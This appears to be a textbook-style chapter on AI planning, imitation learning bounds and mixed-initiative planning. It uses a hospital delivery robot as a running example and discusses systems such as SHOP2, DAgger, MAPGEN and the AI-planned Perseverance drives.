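One form of advice is a task hierarchy, which contains recipes, called methods, for breaking a task into smaller ones. In an air-travel example from *SHOP2*, the method for transporting a person is to choose a plane, bring it to the person's city if necessary, board the person, fly to the destination and let the person off. The planner still has to choose the plane, but the designer can tell it to first try the planes that would use the least fuel.

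Designers can also write control rules, which identify situations the planner should avoid. For the delivery robot, one rule might be "never leave the pharmacy while an item for delivery is still there". This rules out every plan that makes two trips. A planner with control rules can find any plan that the rules don't exclude, whereas SHOP2 can find only plans that its methods can produce.

The 2002 International Planning Competition in Toulouse compared three planners with hand-written advice and eleven fully automatic ones on problems involving trucks, aircraft, satellites and Mars rovers. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011) reports the results. The table includes the three automatic planners that solved the most problems.

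| Planner | Hand-written advice | Problems solved | Problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Task hierarchy | 899 | 904 |
| TLPlan | Control rules | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | Control rules | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 372 | 428 |
| MIPS | None | 331 | 508 |
| FF | None | 237 | 284 |

The success rates are not directly comparable because the planners attempted different problems. The planners with advice also attempted a set of larger problems intended only for them, although FF, which had no advice, tried 76 of these and solved 70.

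On the smaller problems that both groups attempted, the planners with advice were consistently faster, but their plans were not consistently better. TALPlanner's plans took fewer steps than LPG's when actions could run in parallel, while LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's on problems in which each type of action had a fixed duration. Other comparisons showed no significant difference. Long and Fox could not fully explain the gain in speed, since in several domains the usual control rules seemed to exclude only what FF's automatic method would also have excluded.

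Advice clearly improved the plans for one set of satellite problems. The formal goals were almost trivial, such as pointing each satellite at a given target, but the score depended on how much data the satellites collected along the way. FF's plans met the goals but collected no data. The plans from TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more than those from either automatic planner run on these problems, because the designers of TLPlan and SHOP2 had programmed them with ways to raise the score.

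The organisers had also hoped to measure how much work the advice took to write, but found no useful way to do it. The problems arrived over about two months, and the teams had to study each domain, then write and test their rules in intense sessions. One competitor said that the results would have been significantly worse with less time, and the SHOP2 team reported putting a great deal of effort into its methods. The competition showed that experts could speed up planners greatly within about two months, but not whether the gain was worth their time. Hierarchies do not always take more work to write, since the transport problem that took months to express in PDDL was relatively straightforward to write as a hierarchy.

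Out-of-date advice can make a robot slow without making its plans invalid. Suppose the designer wrote a method for a one-item drawer, which makes the robot finish each delivery before loading the next item. The hospital later fits the two-item drawer, and an engineer updates the domain model but not the method. The robot still takes the antibiotics to ward 5, returns to the pharmacy, and then takes the insulin to ward 6. This takes 635 seconds instead of 270. Every plan works, so there is no error to investigate. Engineers can catch the problem by running the planner without its advice on a few small test cases and checking whether it finds faster plans.

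A control rule can fail more visibly. If three items are waiting and the drawer holds two, the rule about leaving nothing behind keeps the robot from ever leaving the pharmacy, so the planner reports that no plan exists.

Advice can also become wrong when the objective changes. In SHOP2's air-travel domain, planes can fly slowly or quickly, and flying quickly burns more fuel. "Always fly slowly" is perfect advice for saving fuel, but the planner would still follow it if the airline wanted to save time instead. Changing the advice to "always fly quickly" wouldn't reliably save time, because the extra fuel use can cause refuelling delays.

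### Planning around people and their expectations

The delivery problem so far contains no people. Tulli and colleagues trace the label "human-aware" to early work by Alami and colleagues (2005), which showed that a robot must model people's behaviour and infer their goals to interact with them smoothly.

The simplest way to make a planner account for people is to give it fixed constraints, as in "Grandpa Hates Robots", one of the systems that Kambhampati and Talamadupula discuss. A hospital might forbid a robot to enter a ward's unloading bay while a nurse is using it. To plan around this constraint, though, the robot has to predict when the nurse will be there.

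Chakraborti describes a method for making such predictions in a search-and-rescue setting, where a robot and a human commander both need a limited supply of medical kits. The robot has a model of the commander and a probability for each goal the commander might have. It uses these to estimate how likely the commander is to be using a kit at each moment, then chooses a plan that overlaps as little as possible with that use. The two do not coordinate, so the robot alone must avoid conflicts.

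The same idea can change the order of the hospital deliveries. Suppose the robot estimates from the drug-round timetable that there is an 80% chance of a trolley blocking the bay at ward 5 between three and five minutes after it starts loading, and a 10% chance after that. If the bay is blocked, the robot has to wait 120 seconds. It would reach ward 5 after 195 seconds if it delivered the antibiotics first, and after 325 seconds if it delivered the insulin first. The expected times are:

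- Antibiotics first: 270 + 0.8 × 120 = 366 seconds
- Insulin first: 330 + 0.1 × 120 = 342 seconds

The robot should therefore deliver the insulin first, even though that route is longer. But if the ward moves its drug round to two minutes later and nobody updates the timetable, the two probabilities swap. Delivering the insulin first would then take 426 seconds on average, compared with 282 for the other order. This failure is fairly easy to detect if the robot records its predictions, because the bay will be occupied on most of the visits when the robot predicted it would be free.

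Chakraborti also considers a robot that uses its predictions to offer help nobody has asked for, such as fetching a medical kit that the commander will soon need. Because the commander isn't expecting this help and hasn't committed to waiting for it, help that looks useful in the plan may not be useful in practice, for instance if the commander has already gone to get a kit. The method therefore restricts when the robot may step in.

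Even a robot that stays out of people's way can surprise them. In Guan and colleagues' household tests, Fast Downward sometimes produced plans that were physically possible but odd, such as putting a knife on a toaster when the knife wasn't in use. GPT-4's own plans rarely contained such actions, although most of those plans failed for other reasons. In 2015, Chakraborti listed making plans that match people's expectations as a direction for future work.

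A planner can balance cost against surprise by choosing the plan π that minimises

c(π) + λ · d(π, πₑ)

Here c(π) is the plan's cost, πₑ is the plan an observer expects, and d measures how different the two plans are. The designer sets λ, which determines how much extra cost is acceptable to avoid surprising the observer.

Suppose staff expect the insulin to arrive first because it is more urgent. One way to measure the difference between two plans is to list all the distinct actions in either plan and find the share that appears in only one of them. The plans for the two delivery orders contain nine distinct actions between them. Five appear in both, namely the two loadings, the two unloadings and shutting the drawer. The four drives appear in only one plan each, so the distance is 4/9. The totals are:

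- Antibiotics first: 270 + (4/9)λ
- Insulin first, as expected: 330

The planner chooses the expected order if λ is above 135 seconds. This measure does not account for the order of actions, and it differs between these two plans only because each order requires different drives. A designer who wanted to preserve the order itself would need another measure.

If the assumed expectation is wrong, the robot can become both slower and more surprising. If λ is 200 but staff expect the robot to visit the nearest ward first, the robot spends an extra minute delivering the insulin first, and a nurse on ward 5 wonders why the antibiotics haven't come. Different observers may also expect different things. A pharmacist who knows that the insulin is urgent and a nurse who knows only that ward 5 is closer cannot both see the plan they expect.

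The formula can guarantee that a plan is close to πₑ, but only people can confirm that πₑ is what they expected. If it isn't, the robot's log won't show the error, because the robot carried out its chosen plan perfectly. The error shows in what people do, such as following the robot down the corridor or pressing its stop button. This supports Tulli and colleagues' view that studies with human participants are the most reliable way to evaluate human-aware systems.

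### Producing several plans for unstated preferences

Tulli and colleagues note that designers may not know what people want, since preferences can be private or complex. The method by Ghasemi and colleagues offers varied plans for this reason, and is meant for problems where the outcomes of actions are uncertain.

The delivery problem, which has no uncertain outcomes, shows why variety has to be an explicit aim. Suppose there is also a back corridor to ward 5 that takes ten seconds longer than the main one. The robot now has three good plans:

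- Antibiotics first by the main corridor: 270 seconds
- Antibiotics first by the back corridor: 280 seconds
- Insulin first: 330 seconds

If the planner offers the two fastest plans, both will deliver the antibiotics first, which doesn't help someone who wants the insulin first. A diverse planner could instead consider every plan that takes at most 25% longer than the fastest, or up to 337 seconds, and choose the two that differ most. By the same measure as before, the two antibiotics-first plans differ by only 0.25, because they share six of their eight distinct actions. The insulin-first plan differs from each of them by 0.44, so the planner would offer it and the faster of the other two.

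The cost limit and the measure of difference are both assumptions about people. With a limit of 20% instead of 25%, the planner would accept only plans of up to 324 seconds, which would exclude the insulin-first plan. The measure of difference treats a change of corridor as a real alternative, though the staff may not care which corridor the robot uses.

A varied set of plans also cannot make up for something missing from the domain model. If patients on ward 5 mind the chime the robot plays on arrival, and the model has no action for arriving silently, every plan in the set will include the chime. Tulli and colleagues similarly warn that fixed assumptions about people can be limiting, although they found such assumptions effective in the settings of the surveyed papers.

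When people choose from the set, these failures are fairly easy to see, because people reject every option or keep asking for the same change. If the robot chooses, nobody sees the alternatives, so a badly chosen set may go unnoticed.

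## Training from demonstrations alone or with an expert's corrections

Some skills are easier to show than to write into a domain model. A porter who steers trolleys around beds may not be able to state the rules they follow, but can drive the delivery robot with a joystick while it records. The hospital can either collect all the recordings and then train a policy on them once, or let the half-trained robot attempt the route and then ask the porter what the robot should have done differently.

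The porter gives both kinds of input before the finished policy is deployed, but sees what the robot gets wrong only when correcting it. For more than a decade, theory suggested that seeing these mistakes matters a great deal on long tasks. Results since 2024 suggest that it matters little under ideal conditions and enormously under some realistic ones.

### Copying the expert, and asking about mistakes

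*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to train from demonstrations. After the porter has recorded several full trips, a learning program searches a set of candidate policies for the one whose actions best match the porter's in the recorded situations. The robot then uses that policy on its own.

This ignores the fact that a robot's action affects what it encounters next, unlike labelling photographs, where a wrong label on one has no effect on the next. If the porter always drives down the middle of the corridor and the copied policy steers the robot ten centimetres to the left, no recording shows the corridor from the robot's new position. Its next action is then partly a guess, and a poor guess takes it further from anything the porter demonstrated.

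*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example of how such errors build up. A program writes a sequence of symbols, predicting each one from the one before. It is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous symbol. When it relies on its own previous symbol instead, one mistake makes the following symbols wrong too, until another mistake cancels it. According to the paper's formula, the program can then make about 29 mistakes in 100 symbols instead of one.

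Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which gathers training data in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. The porter drives the route, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot drives the route with that policy and logs every situation it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. The porter goes through the log and gives the right action for each situation.
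4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designers keep the policy that does best on a test.

The porter's answers come too late to change the logged trip, but they teach the robot what to do the next time it is ten centimetres off centre. The porter can also take the controls for part of each early trip, because the first policies may make mistakes that lead to situations a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert drives only in the first round, often performed best. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a human player, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program.

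### What the bounds promise

Suppose a trip has 100 decisions and the robot can earn one point for each, so the horizon H and the highest possible total R are both 100. The theory gives an upper bound on how many points the trained robot loses, on average, compared with the expert. The bound depends on the number of recorded trips, n, and the number of candidate policies, |Π|, since a larger set contains more policies that match the recordings by luck. With 10,000 recordings and about 22,000 candidate policies, log|Π| is 10 and log|Π|/n is 0.001. A neural network can represent far more policies than this, so the figures below show how the bounds scale, not how well a real robot would do.

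DAgger's bound also depends on the *recoverability parameter* μ, which is the most points that a single wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over. If the robot's worst possible mistake is to enter the wrong corridor, and the porter would lose two points bringing it back, μ is 2.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compares the classic bounds with its own new bound. The table omits constants, and ε stands for log|Π|/n.

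| Method | Bound on points lost | With H = R = 100, μ = 2 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, classic analysis | R × H × ε | 10 |
| DAgger | μ × H × ε | 0.2 |
| Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss | R × ε | 0.1 |

The classic analysis starts from the rate of errors per decision, here 0.001. A trip of 100 decisions then has up to a 10% chance of containing an error, and an error can lose all 100 points, so the bound on the expected loss is 10 points. With DAgger, the error rate applies to situations that the robot itself reaches, so each error loses at most the 2 points needed to recover, and the bound is 100 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.2 points. This advantage depends on the robot being able to recover easily from every mistake. If a single wrong turn could send it down a staircase at the start of its trip, μ would be about 100 and DAgger's bound would also be 10 points.

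The third bound comes from scoring candidate policies differently. The *logarithmic loss* of a decision is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the action the expert took. The loss is small when p is 0.9 and large when p is 0.01. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total loss over a recording measures how probable the policy made the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore limits how often a trip contains any disagreement with the expert, rather than how often the policy errs per decision.

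The robot and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that a trip contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. Foster and colleagues can therefore apply an estimate based on the expert's recordings to the robot's own trips. If that chance is 0.001 and a disagreement loses the robot at most 100 points, the expected loss is at most 0.1 points per trip.

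This doesn't show that cloning is twice as good as DAgger. Both figures are upper limits, and the full version of the cloning bound contains a factor of eight. What it does show is that the classic figure of 10 overstated the danger of cloning, provided that several assumptions hold:

- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The set of candidate policies contains the expert's own policy, so the robot can sense everything that the expert reacts to.
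- A single policy, or one set of learned parameters, serves the whole trip.
- The recordings contain no errors, and the robot later works under the same conditions.

The choice of logarithmic loss matters less than these assumptions. Foster and colleagues show that counting mismatches gives a bound of the same form if every candidate policy is deterministic and the chosen one matches the recordings perfectly. The advantage of logarithmic loss is that its guarantee weakens gradually as the fit worsens.

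### Why interaction brings no general gain

Foster and colleagues showed that no version of DAgger can beat the new bound in general. They constructed a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, on which any method loses at least a constant times H/n points, whether or not it asks the expert questions. Mistakes in this task are easy to recover from (μ = 1), a condition that was supposed to favour interaction.

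Interaction still has no general advantage if the first assumption is relaxed so that the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation. The worst-case figure for cloning rises to about 3.2 (100 × √0.001), but interactive methods face the same obstacle.

Interaction can still help with particular sets of policies. The clearest case is a robot that learns a separate rule for each of its 100 decisions. If each rule is as complex as the earlier single policy, log|Π|/n rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The bound for cloning with logarithmic loss goes back up to 10, while the bound for DAgger stays at 0.2. The older results that favoured interaction apply to this case, but almost all practical systems share parameters across steps.

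Foster and colleagues also describe cases in which part of the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but easy to correct for. A porter might back out of a crowded pharmacy in dozens of different ways but always take the same turn to the lift. A robot trained only on recordings has to learn all of those manoeuvres, whereas one that can ask the expert may back out clumsily and then learn how to reach the lift from wherever it ends up. In another case, the learner benefits from deliberately visiting a situation the expert always avoids, because the expert's answer there identifies the right policy at once. Foster and colleagues call both cases somewhat contrived.

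A more common problem is that no candidate policy matches the expert exactly. If the best one disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of decisions, the classic bound for cloning rises by another 10 points (100 × 100 × 0.001), and this is tight in general. Foster and colleagues leave open how much interaction helps in such cases.

In their experiments, the expert was always a trained neural network and the learner used the same kind of network, which guaranteed the second assumption. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 on Walker2d, a simulation of a two-legged walker, and on the Atari game Beamrider. With the expert's total score scaled to 1, the loss from cloning hardly changed with the horizon on Walker2d and shrank slightly on Beamrider. A longer horizon made cloning slightly worse on a simple driving game with obstacles. It also made cloning worse for a small language model that had to close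 brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute both effects to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the task got longer, and a measure of the networks' complexity rose too. These experiments support the claim about the horizon but did not compare cloning with DAgger.

### Paying for each answer

The comparison so far counts trips, but in DAgger the expert has to label every decision in each trip. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue that it makes more sense to count labels. After each trip, their method, STAGGER, asks the expert for the right action in one randomly chosen situation from that trip and updates the policy before the next one. The expert therefore never gives 100 answers about the mistakes of a single outdated policy.

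With the earlier numbers, cloning needs 10,000 recordings of 100 decisions each, or a million recorded decisions, to lower its bound to 0.1. STAGGER's bound is μ × H × log|Π| divided by the number of answers, so it reaches 0.1 with 20,000 answers (2 × 100 × 10 / 20,000). An answer probably takes more effort than a recorded decision, because someone has to think about an unfamiliar situation. STAGGER still takes less effort overall if an answer takes less than 50 times as much effort as a recorded decision. That threshold is the ratio R/μ, which depends on how easy it is to recover from a mistake and falls to about 1 if a single mistake can ruin the trip.

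This result is compatible with the one by Foster and colleagues because it uses a different measure of cost. Li and Zhang assume that the 20,000 trips the robot must make to collect the 20,000 answers, many of them with poor policies, are free. That is reasonable in a simulator but not in a hospital corridor. They also price each answer separately, though they note that a person who takes over from a robot may provide a run of corrections for less than the same number of separate answers would cost.

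The tests of STAGGER used four simulated walking and running tasks, Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, each with a horizon of 1,000 steps and a trained network as the expert. With half as many labels as behavior cloning, STAGGER matched or surpassed it on several tasks. The reduction in labels was smaller on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks.

Recordings and questions can also complement each other. Li and Zhang's hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every candidate policy that contradicts the recordings, then asks questions to choose among the rest. They constructed a task in which this takes much less expert effort than using either source alone. In the hospital version of that task, the robot's usual route runs beside a staircase, where any wrong move ends the trip. It sometimes crosses a wide hall, where a wrong move takes the robot into an alcove that the porter never enters.

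A robot trained only on recordings learns to avoid the stairs but gets stuck whenever it strays into the alcove. A robot that has no recordings and learns only by asking questions keeps falling down the stairs before it has learned much about the route. With the hybrid method, the robot learns from the recordings to avoid the stairs, and a single answer in the alcove is enough to show it the way out.

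The hybrid also did well on the four simulated tasks. Li and Zhang spent an eighth, a quarter or half of a fixed budget on recordings and the rest on questions. When an answer used twice as much of the budget as a recorded decision, the hybrid beat both pure methods if the split was suitable. When the two used the same amount, the hybrid was about as good as STAGGER, and better on Ant.

### When actions are continuous

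The argument for cloning with logarithmic loss relies on the robot matching the expert exactly for whole trips. That is possible when the action is "left", "right" or "straight on", but a steering angle can take any value, and a learned policy will almost never match the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use smooth curves to illustrate the problem. With enough samples, a learner can get arbitrarily close to such a curve, but the expected share of points where it is exactly right remains zero. The bound of 0.1 therefore doesn't carry over, and the robot's performance depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

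They found that deviations can grow exponentially even in systems that seem safe. In one family of tasks, the effects of any disturbance die away quickly, whether the expert is in control or nobody is. Yet for any method that learns only from recordings and produces a simple policy (one that responds smoothly to the situation, with at most a fixed amount of randomness), there is some task in the family where the error on deployment grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 at H = 100 and 17,000 at H = 200. If the system can be unstable without the expert, the factor can be 2^H, and no type of policy avoids it.

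A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a robot's sideways error grows by 5% at each step without correction. In one version, the error stays on the same side, and in the other it switches sides at each step. The learner doesn't know which version it has. A correction of −1.05 times the error removes it completely in the first version but more than doubles it at each step in the second. With no correction, a one-millimetre error grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps in either version. The expert's recordings don't help the learner tell the versions apart because the expert never leaves the centre line. Asking the expert what to do at a single off-centre position would reveal which correction works.

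Simchowitz and colleagues ran several methods on a simulated system built to be difficult in this way. Plain cloning with a small neural network accumulated large errors. Diffusion Policy, which can represent several distinct actions for the same situation, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Random actions beat all the learned policies because this system settles down by itself unless something pushes it consistently in the wrong direction. As the cloned policy trained, its error on held-out recordings fell while its error in deployment rose, so a designer who looked only at the recordings would have thought it was improving.

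Continuous actions don't always cause such trouble. Foster and colleagues found that longer horizons did not hurt cloning in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The exponential results describe the worst tasks in a family, and Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning can avoid exponential growth if the expert reliably corrects disturbances and the recordings cover the possible situations widely enough. A porter who wobbles a little and corrects it provides examples of recovery that a perfect driver never would. If the wobbles are deliberate, the log should mark them so that the robot learns only the corrections.

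### When the expert makes mistakes

Real experts make mistakes. Suppose the porter has a 5% chance of pressing a wrong button at each decision. A faithful copy would also press a wrong button 5% of the time, but the hospital wants a robot that drives as the porter would without the mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem and found a much larger difference between the two ways of training than the classic theory suggested.

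For recordings alone, their bound grows by a factor of

(1 − η)^−(H + 2)

where η is the error rate. Leaving aside constants, 5% noise multiplies the number of recordings needed by about 187 at H = 100 (0.95⁻¹⁰²) and by about 31,600 at H = 200 (0.95⁻²⁰²). The 10,000 recordings of the earlier example would become 1.87 million for the shorter trip and 316 million for the longer one.

The reason is that one slip can spoil the rest of a recording. If a wrong turn takes the robot to a part of the building where nothing it sees is relevant to the usual route, only the decisions before the slip are useful. At 5% noise, about one trip in 169 gets through 100 decisions without a slip, and about one in 28,500 gets through 200. Useful recordings of the last part of a long trip are therefore rare. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method that uses only recordings can avoid this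 exponential growth, even if it is given the error rate and the kinds of errors to expect.

With interaction, the robot makes the trip and the porter labels the situations it reaches. A slip then spoils one label but doesn't send the robot into the wrong part of the building. The robot can ask again on later trips and go with the most common answer. If the expert always intends the same action in a given situation, noise multiplies the number of trips needed by 1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))², where η is the noise rate and ρ is the highest probability that a slip produces any particular action. For slips spread evenly over four buttons, ρ is 0.25, and 5% noise raises the number of trips by about 14% at any horizon. If the expert's intended actions vary, the guarantee is weaker, and the number of trips grows with the square of the horizon.

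Sriraman and colleagues tested this on language models, with a larger or better-trained model as the expert. The first task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out the running total at each step. The noisy expert had a 20% chance at each step of replacing its answer with a random digit, and after its first wrong total it gave only random digits. They estimated that about 0.3% of the three million recordings, or roughly 8,800, contained no wrong total. Cloning learned nothing useful from the recordings, while two versions of their interactive method, NAIL, reached perfect accuracy. With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest, as expected from the earlier theory.

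Standard on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model assesses it word by word, also failed when the teacher was the noisy expert, so interaction alone was not enough. The student picks its words partly at random, so it often made an early mistake, and the teacher's feedback after that was worthless. NAIL has the student write its most probable word each time, so it went longer before making a mistake. The expert's feedback was therefore useful only when the student's answer so far was reasonable.

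The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems. The student was a small model that started at 9% accuracy. Its teacher, a larger model, scored 60% at normal settings and 0% when the researchers made its word choices extremely random. With the normal teacher, every interactive method clearly beat cloning, and the best reached about 40%. The student was smaller than the teacher and probably couldn't match it exactly, so this result also suggests that interaction helps when the second assumption fails. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard distillation failed. Sriraman and colleagues write in the main text that only one version of NAIL had any success with this teacher, but they report in the appendix that both versions improved on the student's starting score.

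The noise in the addition task was deliberately chosen to be more harmful than many real errors. Many wrong turns in a hospital, for example, leave the robot somewhere familiar, and the rest of the recording is still useful. In further tests with shorter sums and less noise, a few errors sometimes helped cloning, presumably by showing the model unusual situations.

People's answers may also be noisier than recordings, because a porter who looks at a logged image has to imagine which way to steer without feeling how the robot responds. Li and Zhang mention that labelling after the fact can produce inconsistent answers. The theory assumes that the expert drives and labels equally accurately, and the newer experiments used neural networks as experts. If porters made mistakes in 5% of decisions while driving but 30% while labelling, interaction would lose some of its advantage, although its cost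 would still not grow exponentially with the length of the trip under the assumptions above.

### When recordings made in advance are enough

A designer can reasonably rely on recordings alone if the following conditions hold:

- The robot can sense what the expert reacts to. One way to check is to have the porter drive from another room, using only the robot's cameras and sensor readings. If the porter drives worse, the robot lacks information that the porter normally uses.
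- The expert is consistent. Two recordings of the same junction under the same conditions should show the same choice.
- The expert's error rate is well below one per trip. At H = 100, an error rate of 0.1% multiplies the recordings needed by about 1.1 in the worst case, and a rate of 1% by about 2.8.
- The actions come from a short list, or small deviations die away under the learned policy. With continuous steering, the recordings should include recoveries from off-centre positions.
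- One policy serves the whole task, and longer trips contain more of the same decisions instead of harder ones.
- The recordings cover the conditions in which the robot will work. Trips recorded on quiet Sundays may include no corridor full of beds.
- Recorded decisions are cheap compared with answers. If an answer costs less than R/μ times as much as a recorded decision, and trial trips are safe and cheap, asking questions is likely to be the better investment.
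- The finished policy does well when it drives the robot itself, in a simulator or an empty corridor. A good match with held-out recordings is not sufficient evidence of this.

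## Letting people question and change a plan before it is carried out

A planner with a correct domain model can still produce a bad plan if it lacks a fact that someone on the ward knows. One way to supply that fact is to show people the plan before the robot acts on it. They can ask questions about the plan, then accept, edit or reject it. If they edit it, the planner repairs the rest of the plan to fit. Researchers call this *mixed-initiative planning* because both people and the software contribute to the plan.

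In the two-ward delivery problem, the planner proposes taking the antibiotics to ward 5 first. The pharmacist knows that the insulin is more urgent and asks why it comes second. A useful answer would be that reversing the order gets the insulin to ward 6 only ten seconds sooner (after 260 seconds instead of 270) and delays the antibiotics by 130 seconds. The pharmacist decides to keep the order, but then remembers that the patient who needs the insulin has just moved to ward 5. After the pharmacist corrects the ward, the planner returns a plan with one stop that takes 205 seconds. Without the correction, the robot would have delivered the insulin to the wrong ward.

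### Planning the 2004 Mars rovers' days

NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004. Each day, staff on Earth had 19.5 hours to analyse the latest data, choose the next day's activities and prepare the commands. These activities included photographing the landscape, warming up a camera and moving the arm. Scientists requested more observations than a rover could carry out, so that none of its capacity would be wasted. Someone then had to decide which requests to keep and when to schedule them, while obeying safety rules such as not moving the arm during a drive.

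This person, the Tactical Activity Planner, used the planning program MAPGEN. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes three ways to use it. "Plan everything" let the program choose and schedule as many observations as it could. With "plan selected goals", the user picked a few observations and the program fitted them into the existing plan. "Place selected goals" also let the user choose an approximate time for a single activity.

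"Plan everything" came close to its goal of including as many observations as possible, but staff rarely used it. One reason was that they had to defend the plan at a daily approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it. Early tests had shown that a plan built entirely by the program was too hard to analyse in the time available, and its structure was hard to explain. Staff preferred to add a few observations at a time, which gave them a plan they understood and a usable version at almost any moment.

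The second reason was that the program didn't account for everything that made a plan good. Scientists would least mind losing certain observations, and engineers cared about how the rover used its energy over the day and how hard the plan would be to turn into commands. MAPGEN accepted only strict limits on timing. A scientist could require three pictures of the atmosphere to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest spacing that would fit.

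Staff could drag an activity to another time, put it back in a list of unplanned requests, or change the constraints themselves. During a drag, MAPGEN allowed only times consistent with the rest of the plan, then moved other activities where necessary. It kept its repairs as close as possible to the previous plan, so that one edit would not rearrange a day the user had already checked.

MAPGEN's main weakness was in answering questions. When an activity would not fit, staff wanted to know why, but the program could only list a set of conflicting constraints. During planning, this list could contain hundreds of items, and only the developers used it, for debugging. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to shorten such lists about tenfold, which would still leave dozens of items in the worst cases. Staff also wanted to ask what they would have to give up to drive further, and to break a rule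 temporarily while rearranging a plan, but MAPGEN supported neither.

This account comes from MAPGEN's developers and does not compare its plans with ones made by hand. Still, the staff regularly avoided the most automatic option even under severe time pressure, which is good evidence that they valued control. Bresina (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, reported that the mission was still using MAPGEN after more than two years and that lessons from it had influenced the planning system for NASA's next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory.

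### The AI-planned drives of Perseverance

NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, the first drives on another planet planned by AI. For 28 years, human drivers had studied the terrain and sketched each rover's route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, a version of Anthropic's Claude that can analyse images chose the waypoints from orbital images and slope data.

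Engineers cannot steer a Mars rover as it drives because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Their last good chance to correct a route is before they send it. For the AI-planned drive, they ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL says this tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way.

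The engineers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and one of them, Spirit, got permanently stuck in it in 2009.

NASA JPL does not mention these edits, and writes in its article that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". Only the company that made the model describes the changes as minor. An orbital image published by NASA shows the planned and actual routes for 10 December, but a difference between them may not be a human edit, because the rover can steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself.

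Claude planned each route as a whole, much as "plan everything" did for a day's activities, but the engineers seem to have had little trouble reviewing the routes. One likely reason is that a route is easier to judge than a full day's schedule. Engineers can draw a route on a photograph and simulate whether the rover will get through, but no simulation can show which observation a scientist would least mind losing. Two drives are too few to show how often this kind of review would catch a dangerous mistake.

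### Explaining a plan by correcting a person's model

MAPGEN's lists of conflicting constraints explained the plan in the program's terms and were not adapted to what the reader already knew. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed starting from the reader's understanding of the task. Their method, *model reconciliation*, looks for the smallest set of facts that would make the robot's plan look right to the reader.

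Let Mᵣ be the robot's model and Mₚ the person's model, each with its own actions, starting situation and goal. The cost of plan π in model M is c(π, M), which is infinite if the plan would fail in that model, and c*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. The robot's plan π is the best in its own model, but the person has reason to question it if

c(π, Mₚ) > c*(Mₚ)

An explanation is a set of corrections that bring the person's model, Mₚ, closer to Mᵣ, producing an updated model M′. It is complete if c(π, M′) = c*(M′), meaning that the person can find no better plan than π after accepting the corrections. The *minimally complete explanation* is the complete one with the fewest corrections. A program finds it by searching through possible corrections to Mₚ.

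Suppose the pharmacist doesn't know that the delivery robot can drive only with its drawer shut. The robot's plan takes 270 seconds, and the pharmacist thinks that leaving out the two "shut the drawer" steps would save ten seconds. The explanation is a single fact, that driving requires a shut drawer. Once the pharmacist accepts it, they can see that the 260-second plan is impossible and the 270-second plan is the best. The pharmacist may have other false beliefs about the robot, such as how long its battery lasts, but correcting them would not help justify this plan.

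A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. In the robot's model, tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person believes that the robot can drive in any posture and that tucking moves only the arm. Telling the person that the robot must tuck its arm before driving is enough to explain why the plan includes tucking.

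If the person later learns that the torso must also be low, but still thinks that tucking moves only the arm, the same plan will look impossible. This would not happen if the original explanation also included the fact that tucking lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if learning about any remaining difference cannot undermine it. Here, the shortest monotonic explanation has two facts, compared with one in the original explanation and three in a full list of differences.

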